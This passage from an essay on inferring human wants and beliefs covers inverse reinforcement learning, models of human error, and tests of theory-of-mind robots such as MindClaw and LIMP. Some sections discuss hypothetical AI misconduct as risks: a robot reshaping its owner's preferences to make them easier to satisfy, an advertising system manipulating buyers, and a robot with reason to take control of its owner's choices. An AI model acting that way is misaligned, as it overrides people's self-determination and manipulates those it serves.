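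Any reward function can fit Ana's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. For example, the planner could ignore the function and output the steps she takes.

More observation can't settle this, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They use an earlier theorem to show how badly the robot could do. Its *regret* is the value it could have achieved minus the value it did achieve. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. The robot can't rule that function out, since every reward function fits Ana's behaviour when paired with some planner.

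Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits Ana's behaviour also determines it, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for her behaviour with a short addition, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
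2. The habit pair is just her behaviour with a zero attached, so it is about as simple as a pair can be.
3. We can turn the sensible pair into a perverse one by adding two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the planner. The two are therefore about equally simple.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest description of Ana's behaviour takes 10,000 characters. The habit pair might take 10,020, a realistic sensible pair 10,500 and its perverse twin 10,510. A robot that preferred short descriptions would choose the habit pair and conclude that Ana wants nothing. If it somehow excluded habits, the 10-character difference between the other two pairs would give it almost no reason to think that she likes coffee rather than hates it.

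Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair takes a longer program to write down than the habit pair, because a realistic account of a person must include the size of each of that person's biases. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this claim. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help pick out the sensible pair, because the habit pair also runs quickly.

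A real robot sees only a few weeks of behaviour, so it will meet situations it has not seen before. If someone leaves a chair in Ana's way, "she wants coffee and takes short routes" predicts that she will walk around it, but a list of her past steps predicts nothing. This is a good reason to use wants for prediction. However, the perverse twin makes the same prediction, so its success does not show that she likes coffee.

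A better reply is that robots can share our assumptions about people. Nobody who watched Ana would conclude that she is trying to avoid coffee and failing every evening. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that since people often reach the same verdict about one another's wants, they must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity and can't come from observation alone. McCarthy's principle of rationality is one such assumption, and it rules out the perverse planner. A designer can build these assumptions into a robot, and a language model trained on what people write about each other probably learns many of them.

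The reply works less well against the habit explanation, because people do have habits. If Ana gave up coffee last week and still walks to the cupboard every evening, the explanation in the third row of the table is right. People also don't always share assumptions in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

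The principle of rationality by itself also leaves many explanations of a person's behaviour possible. Persiani and Hellström, in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents*, present a program whose only key assumption about the person it observes is that she acts rationally. It searches for combinations of beliefs, goals and available actions that make what she did look as efficient as possible. A combination scores `exp(steps in the best plan − steps in her plan)`, which is 1 if her plan was as short as possible and about 0.14 if it was two steps longer. In one of their examples, a building's control system detects someone walking towards a closed door without first fetching the key, and infers that she wrongly believes the door is open. But she might want to read a notice on the door, and that explanation would also score 1.

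The search can also turn mistakes into wants. If Ana goes to the kitchen, forgets why and comes back, the best-scoring explanation is that she wanted to walk to the kitchen and back. Allowing for random slips doesn't solve this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if every action has some chance of being chosen, the behaviour fits the noisy choice rule under some reward function, but that function may not match what the person wants.

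Knowing how a person reached a decision would help a robot infer what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could read the procedure she followed and knew what each item in it stood for, we would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. A robot can't read Ana's procedure, so it needs good assumptions about the mistakes people make.

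### Mistakes and temptation

Some people smoke every day and wish they could stop. A program that learned from such a person's behaviour could predict him very well but would conclude that he wants to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to show why a robot should not treat people's mistakes as random.

A person's false beliefs can mislead a program in the same way. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that if a model leaves out something relevant, the learned reward function may absorb the traveller's beliefs and constraints. If Ana takes the bus because she hasn't heard about a faster train, a robot that assumes she knows all the options may wrongly conclude that she prefers buses.

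Evans and colleagues extended inverse planning to people who have false beliefs and give in to temptation. They model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay. Suppose someone can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. The $110 is worth 110/2 = $55 to her now, so she takes the $100. If the same choice is 30 days away, the two sums are worth 100/31 = $3.23 and 110/32 = $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger one but changes her mind when the day comes.

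A *naive* person doesn't foresee this change, but a *sophisticated* one does. In the researchers' examples, drawn as paths on a grid, one character sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but ends up in a doughnut shop on the way. Another takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. The program tests different strengths of discounting and amounts of random error, as well as different wants and beliefs. It attributes the first walk either to a lot of random error or to naive planning. If the character is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set off for it, but not so much more that she could resist them.

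The second walk becomes ambiguous if the longer route passes a closed noodle shop. The character may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

In one test, a character went to a doughnut shop on two of three trips and to the café on the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as random error. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. That result has a margin of 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split and shows only that people don't simply count visits.

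People's explanations also depend on what they already know about the character. When 120 people learned that she knew the area and had gone to the café twice before, they rated temptation as the best explanation of her going to the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. In another experiment without this background, people mentioned her tastes or a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, more often than temptation. The program ranked these explanations above temptation too.

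As in the study with the food trucks, the characters had no real wants, so the program's inferences were compared with other people's guesses. They matched fairly well, but Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard. Their method also requires the designer to list the possible kinds of mistake. It covers false beliefs and temptation but not forgetting, so it would still misinterpret Ana's behaviour if she forgot why she went to the kitchen.

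Some mistakes disappear as people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer can infer what a person wants while that person is still learning how to get it. The paper proves that some methods are guaranteed to work if the person's behaviour improves in certain ways, and that no method can be guaranteed to work in other settings.

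Other mistakes persist. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises earlier research for assuming that people's errors clear up with more data, and points to confirmation bias, which leads people to give more weight to evidence that favours what they already think. A false belief can also last because nothing tests it. If Ana never looks on the shelf, she may go on believing for months that it holds only tea, and what she does in that time will reflect the belief.

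### How wrong the model of a person can be

No designer will list every kind of mistake an owner can make, so the robot's model of them will always be somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models as wrong in most applications. The practical issue is whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong conclusions or terrible ones.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared how well a program inferred a simulated person's rewards when it had a correct model of her mistakes and when it assumed that she followed the usual choice rule. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the mistakes themselves did, and some kinds of mistake improved inference when the program had the correct model. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A program that assumes she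 saw both infers that the near one is almost as good.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result applies when actions vary continuously, like the setting of a dial. For any set of observations, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the robot's model, but whose wants are very far from those the robot infers.

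For example, a coffee machine might have a strength dial that runs from 0 to 1. Ana turns it to 1, so the robot concludes that she likes strong coffee. But Ana might behave just as the robot's model predicts, except that if she likes weak coffee, she is a billion times more likely than predicted to choose a setting within a tiny distance of 1. We can make that distance so small that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. Yet her choice of 1 would then be evidence that she likes weak coffee.

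Hong and colleagues consider such people contrived, since their oddity sits exactly where the robot happened to look. For more natural people, they proved that:

`average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × mismatch`

The mismatch measures how far the robot's probabilities for what the person will do differ from the true ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the situations the person gets into. Suppose Ana goes to where she believes her drink is with probability 0.9, but the robot's model gives this a probability of 0.8. The mismatch is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. If *c* is 0.1, the squared error is at most about 0.73 on average. If *c* is 0.01, it could be up to ten times that, so a small mismatch guarantees a small error only when *c* is not too small.

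The number *c* measures how sharply a person's actions distinguish between different wants. The result holds only if *c* is above zero for both the real person and the robot's model of her. Roughly, this means that as a want gets stronger, an action that has become less attractive can't become attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate even more won't make her choose vanilla.

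Even in ordinary cases, the same behaviour can fit very different wants. Suppose a robot is trying to infer how hot Ana likes her coffee, and there is a lukewarm cup beside her. She stays put if she likes it lukewarm, but goes to the kitchen for ice if she likes it cold, or for the kettle if she likes it hot. If the robot sees her go to the kitchen, a small error in its model of her behaviour could make it infer the wrong preference.

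Hong and colleagues tested the optimistic result in small grid worlds where 30 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction. Simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer one worth 1. Some underestimated how often moves went wrong, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the mismatch. The same was true in a game where the player lands a spacecraft and the program infers where the landing pad is.

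The researchers then had ten people play the landing game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A robot that took them for expert pilots might therefore misjudge where the pad was. The program's errors shrank as the researchers shifted its model of the player from an expert pilot towards the network's imitation of the real players.

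This result is encouraging, but the case was easy because the program had to infer only one number and the improved models moved straight towards the truth. A designer who adds temptation to a model of Ana may get her forgetfulness wrong at the same time. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward function fits best, which sets aside the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues described.

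### What people do, say and endorse

One tradition in economics avoids these problems by defining people's preferences by their choices. In the theory of *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s, an observer assumes that people choose rationally and infers their preferences from what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an acceptable approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. An observer using this method on the day of the swap would wrongly conclude from Ana's choice of the cupboard that she prefers tea.

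Even a choice that involves no mistake may not show what someone wants. The economist Amartya Sen criticised revealed preference in 1973, arguing that people who follow a social code may act as if they had preferences they don't have. If Ana leaves the last biscuit for a guest, the robot should not conclude that she dislikes biscuits. She may want her guest to have it, or she may want it herself and think that taking it would be rude.

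A robot could know for certain what its owner wants at each moment and still not know which want to act on. For example, Ana says in the morning that she wants to stop drinking coffee at night. At eleven that night she asks for a cup and enjoys it, and the next day she wishes she hadn't drunk it.

Evans and colleagues' method infers the reward function that a person has before discounting, so it gives priority to what Ana wants in the morning. It does this because the designers classed her later change of mind as a mistake. Someone could instead hold that she is entitled to enjoy her evenings and that the morning's resolution is the mistake. Both descriptions can fit everything she does. The model of a person's errors therefore contains a judgement about which of her wants count, and the robot can't infer that judgement from her behaviour.

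### Wants that the robot can change

Wants also change, and a robot that lives with Ana can influence them. Suppose coffee is worth 10 to her and tea 2, but tea is easier for the robot to make. If the robot brings her tea for months, she may come to value it at 12. The robot has then done well by her new wants, although by her old ones it has brought her the wrong drink every day.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides a formal model of cases in which a person's wants change. The model uses a set of reward functions instead of a single fixed one, and which one the person has can change over time and depend on what the AI system does. The same event can therefore have different values before and after a change. The paper compares eight ways of defining what the system should aim for, and finds that each either risks allowing undesirable influence or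 makes the system too cautious to be practical.

The tea example shows why doing better is hard. If the robot aims to satisfy the wants Ana will have at the end, it has a reason to give her wants that are easy to satisfy. If it aims to satisfy the wants she had at the start, it will keep bringing coffee after she comes to prefer tea for reasons of her own.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an advertising system may manipulate people into buying something and then infer from their purchases that they like it. They propose that a machine *overrides* a person's wants when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by her own reward function. But to apply this test, the machine must already have the right pair of reward function and planner.

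Even a robot that has correctly identified its owner's wants and how she acts on them may have a reason to take control. Suppose Ana's ordinary mistakes mean that she gets 60 per cent of what her evenings could be worth to her. A robot that completely controlled her behaviour could get her 100 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of Milli and colleagues' case against blind obedience. They concede that their formalism cannot yet represent ideas such as self-determination. A person may want to run her own life, mistakes included, and a designer would have to represent that want for the robot to respect it.

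### What questions and corrections add

The robot can't tell from Ana's trips to the kitchen whether she likes arriving there, but it could ask whether she would rather spend the next minute in the kitchen or the living room if it made no difference to her coffee. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. This requires unlimited answers from Ana, with errors that follow the choice rule. If she compares only whole evenings that all begin from the same starting point, the ambiguity about potentials remains.

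The robot learns more from Ana's answers if they contain errors. If she picks coffee over tea nine times out of ten, the robot can work out how much better she likes it. If she picks coffee every time, it learns only the order of her preferences, which may not be enough when results are uncertain. Suppose the robot can make tea now or go to a shop that has coffee half the time. If coffee is worth 10 to Ana and getting neither drink is worth 0, the trip is worth 5 on average. Ana prefers coffee whether tea is worth 2 or 8, but the robot should go to the shop in the first case and make tea in the second. It could find out which case applies by asking whether she would rather have tea or an even chance of coffee or nothing.

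Questions also make it easier to separate wants from beliefs. On the day of the swap, Ana's walk to the cupboard and her request for what is in it both depend on where she thinks the coffee is, but her answer to "coffee or tea?" does not. A robot that is unsure what its owner believes should therefore ask about outcomes, such as which drink she would like, rather than means, such as which door to open.

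Asking Ana what she wants doesn't fully avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because answering is also behaviour. A perverse planner who hated coffee would say she wanted it. The robot still has to assume that Ana understands the question and answers honestly, but that is usually much safer than assuming that she knows where everything in the kitchen is.

Corrections provide evidence about situations that didn't exist before the robot came. If it brings coffee to the living room and Ana says she would have liked the walk, it learns something that her own trips couldn't have shown. But a correction can rest on a false belief. If the robot goes to the shelf for her coffee, Ana, not knowing about the swap, may tell it to look in the cupboard. It should tell her about the swap but keep its estimate of what she wants to drink, because she is correcting where it looks.

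Asking a person what she wants helps least when her answers conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. If the robot asks Ana in the morning what it should do if she wants coffee at eleven, she might tell it to refuse. If she then tells it at eleven to forget what she said, it has two clear but conflicting instructions, and asking her again would only add a third.

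## Whether explicit models of wants and beliefs make robots better assistants

A robot's designer has to decide how to store what the robot learns about Ana. Those who favour logic or explicit probabilities expect that storing her wants and beliefs separately will help the robot serve her better and make it easier to check and correct. Experiments can test both claims, but the ones below took place in simulations, online studies and laboratories, not in homes where people live.

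### Removing the belief table

*MindHelper*, the source of David and his apple, tests robots in two household simulators. In some tasks, a false belief hinders a person. In others, the robot must infer an unstated goal from signs such as a person repeatedly failing to do something. The robot watches events as they happen and at each step either acts or does nothing.

The researchers built a system for these tasks called MindClaw, which keeps a *belief table* with two kinds of entry. On the day of the swap, the table would include:

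- `visual_facts[coffee] → shelf`
- `actor_beliefs[Ana][coffee] → cupboard`

A component called the Trigger reads the latest observation, the table and a record of recent steps. It then chooses whether to update the table, reason about the person's state of mind, generate an action or do nothing. Rules guide this choice. A model wrote them beforehand by comparing successful and failed runs, and the program applies the most reliable rules automatically.

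The researchers measured how often each system acted in time when someone needed help, and how often it did not intervene when nobody did. The timing score in the table is the average of these two percentages. A system that never acts scores 50, and one of the video models they tested never acted.

| System | Timing score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 67.81 | 14.36% |
| MindClaw without the rules | 65.26 | 3.06% |
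| MindClaw without the belief table | 61.39 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 55.05 | 3.80% |

The fall from 14.36 per cent to zero is weaker evidence that explicit beliefs help than it looks, because the table also holds the robot's own record of where things are. If the researchers removed both kinds of entry, as their description suggests, the robot would have had trouble fetching David's apple even if it understood his mistake perfectly. A better test would delete only the `actor_beliefs` entries.

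The researchers also designed the rest of MindClaw to read the table. A system designed to work without the table, perhaps from a plain list of who saw what, might perform just as well.

The table seems to have mattered less for deciding when to act. Without it, MindClaw must still have acted in time in at least 22.8 per cent of the cases where someone needed help (2 × 61.39 − 100, since the score for staying out of the way can't exceed 100). None of the models tested on their own did so in more than 12.05 per cent.

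GPT-5.4 had no table, rules or Trigger, so comparing it with MindClaw does not isolate the effect of any one of them. With the table but without the rules, MindClaw completed slightly fewer tasks than GPT-5.4 did alone. Without the rules, the Trigger also did nothing in 60.55 per cent of the cases where it should have recorded a new belief. A record of beliefs is therefore not enough unless the robot also has something that makes it keep the record up to date.

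Even the full system acted in time in only about 36 per cent of the cases that called for help (the abstract gives 36.63 and the results table 35.71), and it completed only about one task in seven. The experiment also gives little evidence about explicit *wants*, because the belief table has no entry for what David wants, and a model has to work that out whenever the Trigger calls for it.

### Following a person through a rearranged house

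A record of beliefs is only useful if it is accurate. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* uses a simulator to measure the accuracy of the robot that keeps a second record of where a person thinks things are. In the simulation, a person leaves her house tidy, and most of the objects in it change places while she is out. She comes home and walks through the rooms for about a minute while the robot follows her. When the robot sees her, it estimates which objects have been in her view and updates its record of her beliefs.

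On average, the robot's record placed each object about 36 centimetres from where the person believed it was. More than a third of this error came from the simulator. Giving the robot perfect information about the objects and the person's movements made almost no difference. The person still had some false beliefs after walking through the whole house, so the robot would have had something useful to tell her.

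However, the person was simulated too, and her beliefs changed by the same rules the robot used to estimate them. She noticed everything in her view. A real owner might look at the coffee on the shelf without noticing it, and the robot would then wrongly assume she knew about the swap.

The researchers also ran the program on a physical robot. It could map its surroundings, find a person and estimate her beliefs, but they give no accuracy figures for the physical robot. They didn't compare it with a robot that lacked the second record. The study is therefore evidence that a robot can track beliefs under favourable conditions, but it doesn't test whether tracking them makes the robot more helpful.

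### A robot that reasons in a logic of belief

Dissing and Bolander, in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, tested a physical robot with real people. *Dynamic epistemic logic* uses possible worlds to represent what each person believes, and has rules for how an event changes those beliefs. In Ana's kitchen it would work like this:

1. At first there is one world, with the coffee in the cupboard. Ana and her flatmate both think it is the real one.
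2. Ana goes out, and the program records that she and her flatmate can no longer see each other.
3. The flatmate moves the coffee to the shelf. The program adds a second world with the coffee on the shelf and marks it as the real one. The flatmate saw the move, so he now thinks the new world is real. Ana didn't, so she still thinks the old one is.
4. Someone asks the robot where Ana believes the coffee is. The program looks up where the coffee is in the world that Ana thinks is real, and answers "in the cupboard".

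In each of the 25 runs, two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three lidded boxes. They moved the cubes, left the room and came back, while the robot followed events through two cameras on tripods. Fifty people took part, and the robot identified the false belief correctly in every run.

In most of the runs, though, someone had to repeat an action because the robot had missed it, usually when a fast movement blurred the camera image. Dissing and Bolander prove that the robot's conclusions about beliefs are right as long as it perceives every event correctly, so their proof doesn't cover these failures of perception. If the robot misses Ana's flatmate swapping the drinks at home, the flatmate won't repeat the swap for it.

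The logic also handles beliefs about beliefs. Dissing and Bolander made up a new task on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot. Person A left the room. B moved a cube from box 1 to box 2 and left, then C moved it back. A returned, moved the cube to box 2 and left again. A and B now both rightly believed the cube was in box 2, but each wrongly thought the other believed it was in box 1. The robot answered questions about these beliefs correctly, although nobody had programmed it for the task. This is good evidence for one advantage of logic, that the same few rules cover cases their designers did not foresee.

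Dissing and Bolander also used the logic to decide when the robot should speak. If a person says she has come to pick up an object, the robot looks for a place `x` that satisfies this formula:

`In(coffee, x) ∧ ¬Believes(Ana, In(coffee, x))`

In words, the coffee is in `x` and Ana doesn't believe that it is. If the robot finds such a place, it tells her about it, and otherwise it says nothing. Similarly, when she reaches for a box that she wrongly believes contains something, the robot tells her where that thing is now, in case she is looking for it.

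These rules are sensible, but Dissing and Bolander present them as illustrations and don't measure how much they help or compare the robot with one that has no logic of belief. The robot has no general representation of wants. It relies on the person to say what she has come for, or assumes that if she reaches for a box, she intends to take something out of it.

Another problem for an assistant is that the logic's standard form can't represent someone recovering from a false belief after hearing the truth, as Dissing and Bolander acknowledge. After the swap, the only world Ana thinks possible is one with the coffee in the cupboard. If the robot tells her it is on the shelf and the program deletes every world where that is false, no world is left. As with conflicting wants, she would then count as believing everything. Dissing and Bolander suggest a richer logic that ranks worlds by how plausible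 a person finds them, so that she can fall back on a less plausible one.

Using probabilities avoids this problem, because Ana can give the shelf a low probability and raise it when she hears the news. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2023) built a probabilistic version of the experiment in which infants helped a man find a toy. In simulation, their program could estimate both whether the searcher wanted the toy and where he thought it was.

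They then set up the same scene with two people and a physical robot to see whether the experiment was feasible. If the searcher missed the swap and goes to the old box, the robot should point to the box that now contains the toy. If he saw the swap and still goes to the old box, the robot should say that he isn't interested in the toy. In this second case, most of the infants in the original experiment went to the box that the man was trying to open. The robot may have inferred the right want, but it gave less help than the infants did.

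### Telling people that something has moved

Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, tested a later version of this approach online with 110 people. Each participant saw one of four simulated robots, which tidied away a teddy bear and a ball. Participants saw where the toys were, then fog hid the scene and the toys changed places. The robot then asked which toy it should collect first.

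| What the robot took into account | What it said when it reached a toy |
|---|---|
| The person's want and belief | Someone has moved the toys. Should it take this one or go to the other place? |
| Only her belief | Someone has swapped the toys. |
| Only her want | It is picking up the toy she suggested. |
| Neither | It is picking up the object. |

The researchers scored each robot's transparency by combining participants' ratings of how well they understood it, how well they could predict it and how far it behaved as they expected. Both robots that took beliefs into account scored significantly higher than either robot that didn't. Modelling the want as well as the belief made no significant difference to transparency, or to how well people thought the robot understood them. In the trust ratings, the only significant difference was between the robot that considered only beliefs and the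 one that considered neither.

The study measured people's opinions of the robots, which may have differed mostly because of the robots' scripted remarks. Two of the robots told the person about the swap. The robot that considered only what she wanted said it was picking up the toy she had suggested while it picked up the other one, which would help explain why people found it confusing.

A robot without a model of beliefs could also have announced the swap, by following a rule to tell people what has moved while they were out. The trial couldn't distinguish between these explanations because the fog hid the swap from every participant. If some of them had watched it, a robot that tracked beliefs could have kept quiet, while one that followed the rule would have told them something they already knew. The experiments with infants included this comparison.

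### Knowing a belief and acting on it

A robot can have an accurate record of what its owner believes and still do the wrong thing. Hu and colleagues cite evidence of this weakness in GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which are now old, so a designer shouldn't assume that current models share it.

MindHelper includes newer models, but it measures only their actions. GPT-5.4 acted in time in 10.59 per cent of the cases that called for help. In the other cases, it may have failed to detect the person's false beliefs, or it may have detected them without inferring that the person needed help.

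The robot that followed a person through her house provides a cleaner test of one part of the problem. The robot listed the objects whose location she had wrong, so a language model didn't have to infer her beliefs. The model was given this list and what she was about to do, such as cook a meal or brush her teeth, and had to pick out the objects that mattered for that activity.

When the researchers gave the model the whole list at once, it found 86 per cent of the relevant objects, but only 56 per cent of its picks were relevant. When they asked about one object at a time and had the model reason before answering, 77 per cent of its picks were relevant, but it found only 41 per cent of the relevant objects. If Ana were wrong about ten things she needs for dinner, a robot using the first method would tell her about eight or nine of them, along with about seven things she doesn't need. With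 the second method, it would tell her about four, along with one she doesn't need.

The researchers prefer the second method because they expect people to dislike irrelevant advice. They used a fairly small model that could run on a local computer, and a stronger one might do better. But the result shows that a robot needs much more than a correct record of someone's beliefs. It also has to judge which of her mistakes matter, and that depends on what she wants.

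To find out whether explicit modelling improves help, researchers would have to change the representation and keep everything else the same. One robot could store each person's wants and beliefs in a table, and another could record the same observations in a dated log in ordinary English. Both would use the same language model, cameras and skills. A third robot could just announce whatever had moved. The owners would see some changes and miss others, and the researchers would count how often each robot provided the right help and how often it interrupted unnecessarily.

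If the table did better than the log, especially in situations its designers hadn't planned for, that would be good evidence for explicit models. If the log did equally well, a robot wouldn't need the table to help Ana, though she might still find the table useful for correcting the robot.

### Explaining surprising actions

Before an owner can correct a robot, she has to understand why it acted as it did. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) studied which explanations people find useful. In one of their examples, someone asks a robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is near the table but goes to the dishwasher first, because the dishwasher is closed and the robot can't open it while holding cups.

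Thirty-three people read descriptions of such scenes online, next to a still picture, and rated six explanations of each from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key facts behind the action scored 4.38 on average. Adding a later action that didn't matter lowered this to 4.06. A long list of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88, and a long list of its intentions scored 3.34. Stating only the robot's overall goal scored 1.59, and stating only the action scored 1.53. People were also more likely to want an explanation when the robot's action surprised them.

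These ratings suggest that a robot shouldn't read out everything in its memory. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that selects what to say. It works for robots that store *plans*, each with conditions for using it and a series of actions, some of which can be smaller plans:

1. For each action, the program keeps a list of the actions that a person would expect next. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the program explains it and adds it to the list. The list can differ from person to person.
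2. To build the explanation, the program collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its present plan and any larger plans this one belongs to.
3. It then looks ahead to the first action that will change one of those conditions, and reports the conditions and the actions up to that point.

In the example, the condition is that the dishwasher is closed, and the action that changes it is opening the door. The robot can therefore say that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open it.

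The advantage of this method is that the explanation comes from the same entries that led the robot to act. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards may be just as clear but wrong about the cause. But participants in the study only rated prepared sentences, which a language model could have written too, and didn't have to tell the two kinds of explanation apart. The researchers built the program after the survey and tested it in a simulation without users, so the study doesn't show whether people can use its explanations to find and correct a fault.

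The explanations were also about the robot's own beliefs and intentions, but Ana might be more interested in what it assumes about her. If she asks for what is in the cupboard and the robot goes to the shelf, it could usefully explain that she was out when the coffee moved and that it thinks she wants coffee. She could then tell it that she knows about the swap and wants tea.

### Showing the owner how the robot understood her

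Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes a robot that lets its user check an instruction before it acts. Its language system, LIMP, works in several steps:

1. A language model translates the instruction into *linear temporal logic*, a logic with symbols for when things should happen. `F`, for example, means "at some point".
2. A fixed procedure turns the structure of the formula back into English. The user reads this and the descriptions of the objects, and can point out mistakes. The language model then tries again.
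3. Other networks find possible objects in images that the robot took earlier, and the program discards those that don't fit the description.
4. A planner works out movements that satisfy the formula.

The second step lets people check the logic without learning to read it. Suppose Ana tells a robot that can wash and fill mugs to wash her mug and then fill it. The correct formula is:

`F(wash(mug) ∧ F fill(mug))`

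This means that at some point the robot washes the mug, and at that point or later it fills it. A language model might instead write:

`F wash(mug) ∧ F fill(mug)`

The second formula requires both actions but doesn't specify their order, so a robot could fill the mug before washing it. Its plan would provably satisfy the formula, but Ana would get coffee in a dirty mug. Quartey acknowledges that a plan can be correct for a formula that misrepresents the instruction. If the English version left out the order, Ana could notice the mistake before the robot started.

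Other mistakes are harder to see in the English translation. LIMP interprets "left" and "right" from the origin of its map, regardless of where the speaker is. If Ana faces the kettle from the side opposite the origin and asks for the tin to its left, the robot will go for the wrong tin. The translation back into English would still read "left of the kettle", so she would approve it.

LIMP also shows the user a three-dimensional view of where it has located each object. This could reveal the mistake, but she can't use the view to correct a wrongly identified object. Quartey says such misidentifications are the main source of error in the part of the system that finds objects.

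The swap shows why checking the words isn't enough. Ana says, "bring me what is in the cupboard", and the robot correctly shows that it will fetch what is in the cupboard. She approves because she still holds the false belief behind her instruction. If the robot showed her a picture of the tea tin, she would see the problem. In McCarthy's terms, the robot should show her both the concept and the thing it stands for.

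This works only if the robot's own information is up to date. LIMP assumes that nothing has moved since it took its images, so after the swap it might show Ana a picture of the coffee in the cupboard. Quartey partly addresses this with another system, REALM, which predicts how the robot's own actions change the scene and updates the map. Those predictions alone would not include the flatmate's swap.

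LIMP represents tasks, places and the order of events, but not what the user believes or why she gave the instruction. Its design therefore supports using formal terms to make a robot's task easier to check, but only indirectly supports storing wants and beliefs in the same way.

### The work of supplying formal terms

Someone has to decide what a formal language can describe. Dissing and Bolander's robot handles people moving cubes in and out of boxes and entering or leaving the room. It recognises the cubes and boxes by printed markers. LIMP has three predicates for the robot's skills and eight for spatial relations. Hobbs and Gordon wrote many axioms about goals but still could not say how people rank their goals.

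Quartey notes that such representations have traditionally taken so much engineering to build and maintain that this limited where robots could use them. Learning can do some of this work. MindClaw's rules came from a model comparing successes and failures, and LIMP uses existing networks to recognise objects that nobody had entered in its map. But even if a robot learns to judge whether `clean(mug)` is true, someone still has to decide that cleanliness matters. Quartey treats finding useful predicates and learning to recognise when they are true as separate problems.

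Ordinary English sentences take much less work to supply than formal ones. Ana can tell a robot that she likes her blue mug warmed on cold mornings, and the robot can store this without a new predicate. But it is then harder for her to know exactly what the robot will do with the sentence.

### Whether changing an entry changes the behaviour

A robot can display a readable account of its owner's wants without using it to decide what to do. AssistanceZero, for example, built just as much of the house after the researchers switched off the search that used its estimates of the player's goal. If someone had then corrected those estimates on a screen, the robot might still have built the same thing.

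Another system in Quartey's thesis, PACTS, learns skills that produce both movements and a readable report. While the robot reaches for a tin, the report might be that the robot will soon be holding it. Quartey stresses that these reports are predictions and don't independently confirm that the action worked. He also points out that accurate reports alone would not show that the reports agree with the movements' effects. If the tin slips, the report could read `holding(tin)` while the robot's hand is empty.

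The best way to find out whether an entry affects the robot's behaviour is to change it and see what the robot does. Suppose Ana tells MindClaw that she knows about the swap, and someone changes `actor_beliefs[Ana][coffee]` from "cupboard" to "shelf". If she then opens the cupboard, the robot shouldn't tell her that the coffee has moved. In Dissing and Bolander's robot, the formula for when to speak guarantees the corresponding result because it checks the person's belief directly. In MindClaw, a model reads the table, and the change may not affect its output. Removing the whole table made MindClaw worse, so the table's contents affect what the robot does, but this doesn't show that changing one entry has the intended effect.

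Researchers could test whether formal entries make correction easier by giving owners robots that make the same mistakes but store information differently. One might have formal entries, another English sentences in a language model's prompt, and a third only what it has learned from examples. The researchers would record how long owners took to find the cause of a mistake, whether their corrections worked in new situations, and whether those corrections caused new mistakes. For example, if Ana tells the robot not to bring her coffee after nine, it should still bring coffee to her flatmate at ten.

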